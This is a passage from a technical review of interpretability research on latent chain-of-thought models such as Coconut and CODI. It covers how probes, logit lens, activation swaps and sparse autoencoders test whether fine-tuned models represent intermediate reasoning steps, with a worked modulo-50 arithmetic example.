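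In one of the paper's problems, one person has 22 medals and another has 5 fewer. The logit lens gives 17, which could be 22 − 5, but could also be 5 + 22 − 10 because the question also contains a 10. The first explanation passed all three checks and the second passed one, so passing a single check is weak evidence. The headline results therefore depend on how many checks are required. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the method verified a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass only one check, but for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The lower figure seems more trustworthy, although the stricter test will miss cases where the model changes its approach or makes a mistake after an edit.

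The method verified solutions much less often when the model's answer was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points for GPT-2 with Coconut. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama barely changed the verification rate with CODI but lowered it by up to 49 points with Coconut. That drop fits the evidence that Llama with Coconut made little use of its latent tokens.

These checks show that the decoded numbers depend on the question in the right way, but not that the model uses them to answer. The earlier investigation of CODI on Llama-3.2-1B provides some evidence that it does for three-step problems, where the third and fifth latent tokens held the two intermediate results. Replacing either token with an average from problems with different intermediate results lowered accuracy, while an average from problems with the same results left it unchanged. The problems came from 20 templates with small numbers, so it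 isn't clear that the model uses the same two positions for every GSM8k problem.

### Stored results or placeholders

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, came to a very different conclusion. They call Coconut's latent tokens uninterpretable placeholders. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, then tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. During the test, they gave each question the latent tokens from a different question. They did the same with written reasoning:

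| Model | Written reasoning, before and after swap | Coconut, before and after swap | Coconut answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

The swap hardly affected Coconut's accuracy, so the latent tokens contained little that helped answer the particular question. But the models had learned to produce latent tokens on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that smaller Coconut models didn't need them. The models were then tested on MMLU, where many questions call for knowledge the model either has or lacks. Their training would not have taught them to store intermediate results for such questions. Written reasoning is also easier to disrupt, because text copied from another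 question may explicitly support the wrong answer.

The latent tokens had some effect, since up to 23.1% of answers changed. In most of the models, the changes helped about as often as they hurt, which looks more like a disturbance than lost reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained LLaMA 3 8B with Coconut on MMLU data in which about 75% of the correct answers were option C. When the model got a question wrong, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% after training on the original data. In a second experiment, on questions that require several facts, they added to each training question a passage that hinted at the right answer without stating it. Accuracy was close to 100% when test questions had the same kind of passage, 13% when they had none, and almost zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer.

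The model clearly learned the shortcuts. It is much less certain that the latent tokens made this worse, because the study had no comparison model trained on the same biased data with written reasoning throughout. Zhang and colleagues note that the shortcut became dominant after the first epoch, when latent tokens began to replace the written steps, but by then the model had also trained longer on the biased data. Singh's experiments with capital letters showed that ordinary fine-tuning can produce equally strong shortcuts.

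### How much depends on the task and how much on the method

The disagreement could come from the task, the training method or both. Evidence from models that share a training method suggests that the task matters more. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe averaged the latent tokens of GPT-2 trained with Coconut, the model lost 26 points on GSM8k and none on ProsQA.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar difference between arithmetic and common-sense questions. They tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. In each test, they set one latent token to zero, let the model continue and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8k, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers. On CommonsenseQA, the rate was mostly below 10%. Latent tokens in the middle often mattered more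 than the others. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model sees in training, so some of the changes may come from general disruption rather than the loss of an intermediate result. That problem applies to both tasks, however, so it doesn't easily explain why arithmetic answers changed more often.

The effect of the training method is less clear. Li and colleagues found that zeroing one latent token usually changed more answers with Coconut than with CODI on the same base model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that replacing all six tokens with averages did more damage to CODI, which lost 31.5 points on GPT-2 and 25.0 on Llama, compared with 26.0 and 5.8 for Coconut. These findings would be consistent if CODI keeps copies of a result in several latent tokens, because zeroing one would then do little harm and replacing all six would do a lot. Neither group tested this explanation.

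The placeholder result and the arithmetic results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues showed that Coconut's tokens carried little useful information on a task the tokens hadn't been trained for. They didn't swap latent tokens between arithmetic problems, which would have tested their broader claim directly.

Even when latent tokens matter, they don't necessarily work like a written chain of steps. Li and colleagues measured how changing one step affected the model's predictions at later steps. In written reasoning, the largest effect was usually on the next step. In latent reasoning, it was often on a token several positions later, and in Coconut, changing an early token frequently had its largest effect on the last one.

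Researchers compared two ways of measuring whether a model had settled on an answer in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they scored the answers in their usual format, one answer already dominated at the early latent tokens. When they read the same hidden states through a separate prompt, both answers kept substantial support until the final step. Claims about when a latent reasoning model settles on an answer therefore depend on how researchers read its hidden states.

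### Tracing two and three steps

Word problems usually have several valid solutions, so it is hard to say which intermediate results a model should represent. In the modulo-50 task, Liang and Pan know the value of every intermediate state, so they could follow the calculation through their small CODI model in more detail.

With three inputs, the only intermediate state is $s_2$. The logit lens gave its correct value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across the six latent tokens, and linear probes decoded it almost perfectly. When Liang and Pan corrupted the last input, $x_3$, restoring any one latent token from the clean run recovered none of the lost accuracy, but restoring the hidden state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. The model evidently carries $s_2$ in the latent tokens, copies $x_3$ directly to the answer position and combines them there.

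The model does much of the computation of $s_2$ before the first latent token. Swapping the hidden state at the marker between the inputs and the latent tokens from one problem to another switched the model's answer to the other problem's 90.1% of the time. When Liang and Pan corrupted $x_2$ instead of $x_3$, restoring the marker after the second layer recovered 100% of the lost accuracy. Restoring the first latent token recovered about 80%, and restoring any of the last few recovered nothing. So the model seems to carry out the first reasoning step largely as it finishes processing the question, and the latent tokens then pass the result on.

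Another experiment shows how they do so. Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to the latent tokens and the markers on either side, which cut accuracy to 3.8%. Then they made one position available at a time:

| Only position available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Marker before the latent tokens | 4.9% |
| First latent token | 87% |
| Second | 97% |
| Third | 94% |
| Fourth | 80% |
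| Fifth | 47% |
| Sixth | 28% |
| Marker after the latent tokens | 4% |

The result for the fifth latent token is surprising, because swapping it between problems had switched the answer in only 0.5% of cases. The model probably has several copies of $s_2$ and doesn't use the fifth token's copy when earlier ones are available, but can use it, with mixed success, when they are not. The blocking experiment can therefore detect usable information that the swap misses, because the swap only measures what the model normally relies on.

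With four inputs there are two intermediate states, and the model formed both. The first could be read from the early latent tokens and the second from those near the end. This is the best evidence that CODI can reason step by step in latent form. The pattern appeared in most of the training runs Liang and Pan tried, but in some they found only the second state.

### What remains after four or more steps

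With four or more steps, the model no longer represented the early intermediate states, only the last one or sometimes the last two. With five steps, for example, $s_4$ was readable in the early latent tokens and $s_5$ towards the end, but $s_2$ and $s_3$ were not. Liang and Pan also varied the model's capacity on a 31-step version, using between 1 and 20 latent tokens and between two and seven layers, and still found mainly the last one or two states.

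They argue that the model can get away with this because many steps in the modulo-50 task destroy information. When the last input is 25, for example, the answer depends only on whether $s_2$ is even or odd. If $s_2$ is even, we can write it as $2k$, and

$$25 \times 2k + 1 = 50k + 1 \equiv 1 \pmod{50}$$

If $s_2$ is odd, it is $2k + 1$, and

$$25 \times (2k + 1) + 1 = 50k + 26 \equiv 26 \pmod{50}$$

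An $s_2$ of 14 and an $s_2$ of 16 both lead to 1, so the value of $s_2$ can't be recovered from the result. If $d$ is the greatest common divisor of the input and the modulus, the step merges each group of $d$ possible states into one. Here $d$ is 25, so 50 states become two.

Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and so merge some states. The chance that none of the last three inputs does this is about 7%. In a long sequence, the answer therefore usually depends on only part of the information in the early numbers, and a model that tracks the last one or two states has much of the information it needs to find the answer.

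None of this happens if the modulus is prime. Modulo 41, for example, an $s_2$ of 14 followed by 25 gives 23, while an $s_2$ of 16 gives 32. Different states always lead to different results, however many steps follow, so a model has to keep all the information to the end.

### Prime moduli and low accuracy

With a modulus of 41, the intermediate states were no longer readable from the latent tokens even in the two-step task, and accuracy was very low. The table gives Liang and Pan's results for sequences of up to 32 numbers. The second column, calculated from their formula, is the average of $\log_2 d$ over all possible inputs. This is the number of bits lost in a typical step if all states are equally likely.

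| Modulus | Bits lost per step | Direct answer | CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.38 | 45.62% | 91.07% | 100% |
| 42 | 1.33 | 35.73% | 66.40% | 100% |
| 45 | 1.07 | 39.94% | 67.05% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 25.81% | 43.95% | 100% |
| 44 | 0.96 | 18.44% | 34.19% | 97.30% |
| 46 | 0.59 | 5.93% | 16.74% | 93.60% |
| 49 | 0.35 | 8.50% | 19.97% | 100% |
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 5.44% | 8.67% | 100% |
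| 43 (prime) | 0 | 5.31% | 8.59% | 28.66% |
| 47 (prime) | 0 | 2.08% | 8.31% | 90.85% |

The change between prime and composite moduli looks more gradual than the divide Liang and Pan describe. CODI's accuracy falls as the steps lose less information, and 46 and 49 are composite but nearly as hard as the primes. This supports their explanation better than a simple divide would. The results still call for caution, because written reasoning was nearly perfect for most moduli but only 28.66% accurate modulo 43. This suggests that something went wrong in training that had little to do with latent tokens.

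Another test of the idea used no arithmetic. The model starts in one of 50 states and applies a sequence of fixed rules, each of which sends every state to some other state. Some rules merge states and others keep them all separate. With two to four steps, the intermediate states were readable with either kind of rule. With seven or nine steps, the last intermediate state was readable if some rules merged states, but not if every rule kept them separate. So the effect doesn't depend on prime numbers as such.

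A CODI model with 8.67% accuracy hasn't learned the task, so its missing intermediate states are unsurprising. The prime moduli therefore aren't examples of successful training without the expected features. The model's training loss might still have been low, because 1,000 epochs on 2,500 examples of each length gave it plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

The composite moduli come closer to the case we are looking for. Liang and Pan say that their findings for 50 largely hold for other composite moduli, and the model reached 91.07% accuracy with a modulus of 48. If that model also represents only the last one or two states on long sequences, it answers well without representing most of the steps in the written solution. But those steps matter least to the answer, so the model would lack features that a person might expect, though it might not lack much that the task requires.

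Having the features does not guarantee accuracy either. On a five-step task, a three-layer model trained to answer directly, with no latent tokens or written steps, formed the whole series of intermediate states, each at the position of the next input. A five-layer model trained the same way showed little or no sign of these states.

### Which loss produces the intermediate states

Liang and Pan tested which of CODI's three losses teaches the model to represent intermediate states, using the 31-step task with modulus 50. When they removed the distillation loss, they could still read the last intermediate state, and the model still copied the final input directly to the answer position. When they also removed the teacher loss, they could no longer read the intermediate state reliably. They conclude that the teacher loss, which trains the shared weights to write out every step, is mainly responsible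 for the model representing these states.

Shen and colleagues found that removing the distillation loss cut CODI's accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 24.5%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liang and Pan's result, which is about whether a state is readable, not about accuracy. A model could learn to represent intermediate results from the teacher loss and need the distillation loss to use them well when it answers. Both results would fit that account, but they come from very different models, one a small transformer trained on number sequences and the other a pretrained GPT-2 solving word problems. Testing the account would require measuring both accuracy and readability in the same model, with and without each loss.

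Liang and Pan also didn't remove the teacher loss on its own. Their comparison shows that the teacher loss makes a difference once the distillation loss is gone, but not whether distillation could produce the intermediate states without the teacher loss. That would be difficult to test in ordinary CODI, because the teacher would then have no training in writing out the steps.

The distillation loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the latent tokens hold intermediate results. In this task, the last intermediate state appeared without any distillation loss. The loss that seems to have produced it is computed only on written text and isn't applied directly to the latent tokens.

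### Results that change between training runs

Most of these findings come from one or a few trained models, and a model trained again in the same way may solve the task differently. Some of Liang and Pan's three-step models formed both intermediate states, while others formed only one. The two measurements of latent reasoning in jointly trained CODI models on Llama-3.2-1B also differ on whether the latent tokens help, with one showing a gain of 4.9 points and the other a loss of 2.4.

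A model based on Qwen3-8B and trained to recall walks, meaning paths through a set of linked items, also had this problem, because a test of which parts of its processing were necessary for its answers gave a different result after retraining. A more basic problem was that the model had mostly memorised its training walks. It scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on those walks but only between 0.11 and 0.19 on held-out ones. Even a consistent test result would therefore have shown mainly how the model retrieved the walks it had stored.

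## How to test for a learned concept, and how far a missing feature can be trusted

Researchers can test whether a fine-tuned model has learned a concept by starting with checks that need only its outputs, then examining its hidden states. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly in increasing order of the resources they need. The order can change for a large model, where another training run can take more resources than all the work on hidden states.

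| Check | What it requires | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on answer tokens, by type of example | Scoring existing data again | A fall in loss that comes only from wording or easy examples |
| Held-out data with new structures | Splitting the data differently before training | Recall of examples, or of templates they share |
| New facts in each prompt | New test data, and often new training data | Answers stored in the weights |
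| Matched baseline and several seeds | More training runs | Effects of other parts of the training, or of one lucky run |
| Probes on the base model and with control labels | True values of the concept and access to hidden states | A feature that existed before fine-tuning, or a probe that memorised |
| Patching or ablation | A guess about where the feature is | Information that the model represents but doesn't use |

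### Checks on the model's outputs

Computing the answer loss separately for each type of example can show what a model is missing. Suppose a model trained on the modulo-50 task represents only the last digit of the intermediate state $s_2$, such as the 4 in 14. When $x_3$ is a multiple of 5, that digit determines the answer and the loss can be zero. For the other 40 values of $x_3$, five answers remain possible, so accuracy is 20% and the loss is at least ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Averaged over all inputs, accuracy is 35% and the loss is 1.31 nats. The cause can't be identified from these averages, but it would be easy to find from separate figures for each $x_3$.

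Such comparisons need a suitable control. Kvinge and colleagues tested whether networks trained on addition modulo 100 had learned that order doesn't matter, by comparing their answers to $a + b$ and $b + a$. A lookup table of correct answers would also pass this test, so they measured how often the networks gave the same answer to other pairs with equal sums. During training, agreement on swapped pairs fell less and recovered sooner than agreement on the other pairs, which suggests that the networks treated swapped pairs differently. When one number in the pair was missing from the training data, agreement stayed above the 1% expected from guessing but didn't recover. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learned some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

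A random held-out set can share a lot of structure with the training set. The first two numbers in the modulo-50 task form 2,401 possible pairs, and 2,500 random training examples would include about 65% of them. A model that had memorised $s_2$ for those pairs and learned only the last step would get about 65% of randomly held-out problems right. If the test set contained only pairs that never appear in training, the model would have to guess. Yerram and colleagues' split by problem structure works the same way.

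Memorised answers don't help if each prompt supplies new facts. For example, the prompt could state the constant to add at each step. With inputs 7, 9 and 3, the answer is 43 if the constant is 1, 1 if the constant is 3, and 5 if the constant is 4. A stricter version would give a new table of moves between ten letters in each prompt and ask where two moves lead. If no two letters lead to the same place, there are 3,628,800 possible tables. Success would show that the model can follow a procedure using facts it has just read, but not that it had learned multiplication or any other fixed knowledge. The model could also still use a shortcut, such as choosing a letter by its place in the table.

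A test needs a matched baseline, which starts from the same model and trains on the same data for the same number of steps, but without the ingredient under study. Coconut's 22-point advantage on ProsQA looked like an effect of its latent tokens until researchers had such a baseline. A test also needs several random seeds. If half of all runs develop a readable intermediate state, three runs in a row will lack it 12.5% of the time, so three failures don't show that a method never produces one.

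### What a successful probe shows

If a probe trained on the base model reads a concept as well as one trained on the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning didn't create the feature. The probe may also have learned to do the task itself instead of reading the concept from the model. Like SIM-CoT's decoder, a flexible enough probe could work out 14 from a hidden state that contains only 7 and 9. A linear probe can compute much less, but it can still memorise.

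Liang and Pan took about 5,000 test problems for each sequence length, kept those the model answered correctly, and trained their probes on 64% of them. That is about 3,200 training examples if the model answered nearly all the problems correctly. With three random numbers per problem, about 74% of the probe's test problems would share their first two numbers with a training example, so a probe that had memorised $s_2$ for each pair could score about 74%. Liang and Pan's probes were almost perfect, so memorised pairs cannot be the whole explanation, but splitting the data so that no pair appears in both the probe's training and test sets would rule out any contribution from them.

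Hewitt and Liang proposed another safeguard, called control tasks, in 2019. Each word receives a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. A control for the modulo-50 task would assign a random number from 0 to 49 to each pair of first two numbers. If a probe predicted these labels almost as well as the true $s_2$, its success with $s_2$ would be little evidence about the model. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used related controls. Its probes recovered numbers from the vectors for number tokens with very high accuracy, but scored 0 on random vectors and on real vectors shuffled among the numbers.

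A probe can also score well by relying on the wording of the examples. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on OLMo-2 1B to separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". The probes were about 96% accurate, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 86%.

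For a harder test, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. A probe trained on three kinds of pair and tested on a fourth, whose key words were mostly different, was 85% accurate, compared with 60% for the word-frequency classifier. This result is much better evidence of a general feature than a high score on more examples of the same kind.

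Even a general feature may not affect the output at the layer where it is easiest to read. In the final OLMo-3 7B checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson could read moral information best at layer 10, but changing the hidden states had the most effect at layer 0. Reblitz-Richardson warns that such results can depend on how strong the change is.

### Equal accuracy with different robustness

Two models can have the same probe accuracy even though noise disrupts the feature much more easily in one of them. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early OLMo-2 1B checkpoint with LoRA on three texts: a collection of fables and fairy tales, repeated simple statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral writing by Darwin. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a probe at each layer and added increasing random noise to the hidden states until the probe's accuracy fell below 60%.

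| Fine-tuning text | Training loss | Best probe accuracy | Mean noise level at which probes failed | Fragile layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 4.3 → 4.0 | 74% | 7.38 | 6 of 16 |
| Repeated moral statements | 5.5 → 1.0 | 75% | 5.63 | 10 of 16 |
| Darwin | 5.0 → 4.4 | 75% | 6.94 | 7 of 16 |

Training on the repeated statements reduced loss by far the most, but it also produced the most fragile feature. Probe accuracy was no higher after training on moral text than after training on Darwin, so it provides no evidence that the moral text taught the model anything about morality.

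The difference in robustness is less certain than the equal accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson tried only five noise levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10), and four of the 16 layers dropping from 10 to 3 would be enough to produce the gap between 7.38 and 5.63. The noise also had the same size regardless of how large the hidden states were. If an example lies at distance $m$ from a linear probe's boundary, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes it across with probability

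$$P = \Phi(-m/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If fine-tuning doubled the length of every hidden state, $m$ would double as well, and the probe would tolerate twice as much noise even though the hidden states contained the same information. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this problem and had not yet run the experiment with scaled noise.

### Why a probe can miss a feature

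When a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the probe cannot read, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. It may also be in a hidden state that was not probed. In the three-number task, Liang and Pan's model has 48 hidden states to probe, four at each of 12 token positions, and only 24 of them belong to the latent tokens. Someone who probed only those 24 would not find $x_3$, although probes can read it almost perfectly at the marker after the latent tokens and with about 85% accuracy at the answer position.

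A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), probes recovered every number in the validation set at Mistral 7B's best layer, but accuracy was low in the first three layers. Probing more places also makes it more likely that some probe succeeds by chance, so researchers should compare the best of 48 real probes with the best of 48 trained on control labels.

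The probe may also assume the wrong kind of encoding. Many language models seem to represent numbers partly as angles on circles, as the networks that grokked modular addition do. If 0 to 49 are placed in order around a circle, 0 and 49 are neighbours, so a linear regression predicts almost the same value for both. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes did poorly on three-digit arithmetic, while other probes, including one that reads an angle, recovered the model's output with high accuracy. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) points out that even the best probe gives only a lower bound on how accurately a layer represents numbers.

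The logit lens has a similar limitation because it can only decode hidden states that are already in the form the output layer uses. A tuned lens first applies a small trained transformation to them. A LessWrong post, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, applied both to CODI on arithmetic problems. The tuned lens recovered the final answer at the first, third and fifth latent tokens, but the logit lens did not.

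A linear probe can fail to detect a property even when the layer encodes it. A puzzle for people learning interpretability uses a small classifier that labels texts for eight properties, such as whether they mention food or a country, with over 95% accuracy on each. One solver trained linear and non-linear probes on a hidden layer with 64 entries and measured their AUC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. The linear probes scored at least 0.995 on seven properties but only 0.487 on countries, while a small neural network scored 0.987 on countries.

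The classifier stored food and countries along the same direction. If $p$ is how far a hidden state lies along it, the sign of $p$ shows whether the text mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country:

| | No country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| No food | Far below zero | Just below zero |
| Food | Far above zero | Just above zero |

A linear probe can only set a threshold on $p$, so it cannot separate values near zero from values far from zero on either side. Squaring $p$ solves this, and $p^2$ alone gave an AUC of 0.976 for countries. Food and countries were independent in the data, so a correlation between them doesn't explain this result.

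The solver also trained a classifier to hide the country feature from linear probes. The classifier was still about 95% accurate on countries, but a linear probe had an AUC of only 0.519, compared with 0.974 for a non-linear one. Neither case shows how often ordinary fine-tuning hides a feature from linear probes, since one came from a puzzle and the other from deliberate training.

Non-linear probes can find such features, but they are also better at learning the task themselves. Control labels show when a probe has memorised its training labels, but not when it reads 7 and 9 and calculates 14 itself. A useful comparison is a probe of the same kind trained only on the input numbers. If it predicts $s_2$ equally well, the success of the probe on the hidden states is not evidence that the model did the calculation.

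### Features that sparse autoencoders miss

A probe can only look for a variable that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels, by learning to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction and $z_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Researchers then examine which inputs activate each feature. If no feature matches the concept, the model may not have learned the concept, or the SAE may have missed it.

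In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial hidden states built from known features. Each hidden state had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. The most common features appeared about once in 16 examples and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features, so an SAE may be especially likely to miss a concept that appears in only a few examples.

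Even when all 3,200 features were equally common, recovery depended on the kind of SAE. The best kind recovered 99.9% of the features, while another recovered only 3 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

Nobody knows the full set of true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns stayed at or near random values. The restricted versions scored about the same as the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on whether single features match concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, and they don't make a missing feature much better evidence that the model lacks the concept.

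Retraining an SAE on the same model can also change its features. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 99.9% of the variance in some models' hidden states lies along one direction. An SAE can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no match in another. Handling the dominant direction separately raised the overlap between two runs' top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

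This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between SAEs trained separately before and after fine-tuning. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer model on English and Python, then fine-tuned copies on Lua code or short stories. They counted a feature as gone if no feature in the fine-tuned model correlated with it above 80%. Of the 16,384 features in the base model's SAE, only 959 persisted in either copy.

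One feature that responded to Python's exception handling had a correlation of only 41% with its closest match in the Lua model. That loss makes sense because Lua doesn't use the same syntax. But some other features may have disappeared only because the researchers trained a new SAE. Training two SAEs on the base model would show how many features seem to disappear even when the model stays the same.

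### Too few examples and faulty code

A probe can also fail because it has too little data. Liang and Pan's probes have 50 × 256, or 12,800, weights. If the model answers nearly all 5,000 test problems correctly, each value of $s_2$ has about 64 training examples. If it answers only 8.67% correctly, as their CODI model did modulo 41, the same procedure leaves about 277 examples in total, or seven per value. A probe trained on so few might miss a state that was present. Liang and Pan's evidence that the states are unreadable modulo 41 comes from the logit lens, which needs no training examples.

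Faulty code can make a trained model look as if it has learned nothing. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than those considered here, to favour responses that scored lower on two existing probes, one for invented facts and one for weak reasoning. When they evaluated four checkpoints, the probe scores were all identical. The loading code had failed to apply the LoRA weights without warning, so they had tested the base model four times. They found the fault by comparing logits. The largest difference between the base model and a loaded checkpoint was 0.000 before they fixed the code and 0.654 afterwards.

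The original probes' AUCs stayed flat at about 0.50 and 0.34 even after the fix, although the training loss had fallen by about 0.23. The experimenters then trained a new probe at each checkpoint with the same labels, and its AUC rose from 0.472 to 0.528 over 200 steps. They concluded that the model had learned along a direction that the original probes didn't measure.

That is possible, and it is a good reason to train new probes after fine-tuning. But an AUC of 0.528 is barely above chance, and the difference from 0.5 would need about 850 examples of each kind to reach two standard errors. The steady rise adds less support than it might seem to, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and the experimenters tested them on the same examples. The fall in loss shows only that the model came to favour the preferred responses more strongly, not how it distinguished them.

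Failure to find a feature is stronger evidence that it is missing if the same method finds it in a similar model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a probe that reads the last digit of a number as an angle from its token embedding. The probe was 84% accurate on a model trained to add nine-digit numbers and 11% accurate, close to chance, on one trained to add three-digit numbers. Since the probe can detect this kind of feature, the second model's embeddings probably lack it in that form, though later layers might represent it.

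### Diagnosing a run with no readable intermediate state

Suppose someone trains CODI on the three-number version of the modulo-50 task. All three training losses level off at low values, but linear probes on the six latent tokens cannot predict $s_2$ better than chance. The first thing to check is the code. The same probes should predict $x_2$ at its own position and detect $s_2$ in another run where it is readable. The loaded model should give different outputs from the model before training. Adding an artificial signal for $s_2$ to the hidden states would show how strong the feature must be for the probes to detect it.

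If the code works, at least five explanations remain:

- The model has memorised the training answers.
- It uses the multiplied-out formula, starting with $x_2x_3$. The order matters because a network that multiplied 7 by 9 first would have 13, which is always one less than $s_2$, and a probe could read $s_2$ from that just as easily.
- It represents only part of $s_2$, such as its last digit. This works only if the training data use a restricted set of values for $x_3$.
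- It represents $s_2$ at another position, such as the marker before the latent tokens.
- It represents $s_2$ in the latent tokens, but in a non-linear form.

These tests separate every pair of explanations:

| Explanations to separate | Test | If the first is right | If the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers, or any of the other four | Accuracy on new pairs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Close to guessing | High |
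| Part of $s_2$, or any of the three below | Linear probes for its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 25 at the latent tokens | Some remainder is readable | None is readable |
| Multiplied-out formula, or another position | Linear probes for $s_2$ at all 48 hidden states | All fail | At least one succeeds |
| Multiplied-out formula, or non-linear form | Similarity of latent tokens between problems with the same $s_2$ but different inputs | No higher than for other problems | Higher |
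| Another position, or non-linear form | Linear probes elsewhere and non-linear probes at the latent tokens | The linear probes succeed | Only the non-linear probes succeed, and they do better than probes on the inputs alone |

The similarity test could compare 7, 9, 3 with 1, 13, 8. Both have an $s_2$ of 14, but they share no inputs and have different answers, 43 and 13. Kvinge and colleagues tested for commutativity in a similar way and found that hidden states for $a + b$ and $b + a$ were more alike than those for other pairs with the same sum.

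If one of these tests finds $s_2$, swapping hidden states can show whether the model uses it. If it does, the earlier swap, from 2, 5, 3 into 7, 9, 3, should change the answer to 34, and a second swap, from 1, 13, 3, which has the same $s_2$ as 7, 9, 3, should leave the answer at 43. If the hidden state carried $x_2$ instead and the model still took $x_1$ from the question, the second swap would change the answer to 27. A hidden state that carried $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately would give the expected answers in both swaps, but it should fail the similarity test.

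If accuracy on new pairs is high and every search for $s_2$ fails, the multiplied-out formula becomes more likely, but it still needs direct evidence. Probes could be used to look for its intermediate value $x_2x_3$, which is 27 for these inputs, and swaps could test whether the model uses it. Finding 27 and showing that the answer depends on it would explain the absence of 14 much better than another failed search would.
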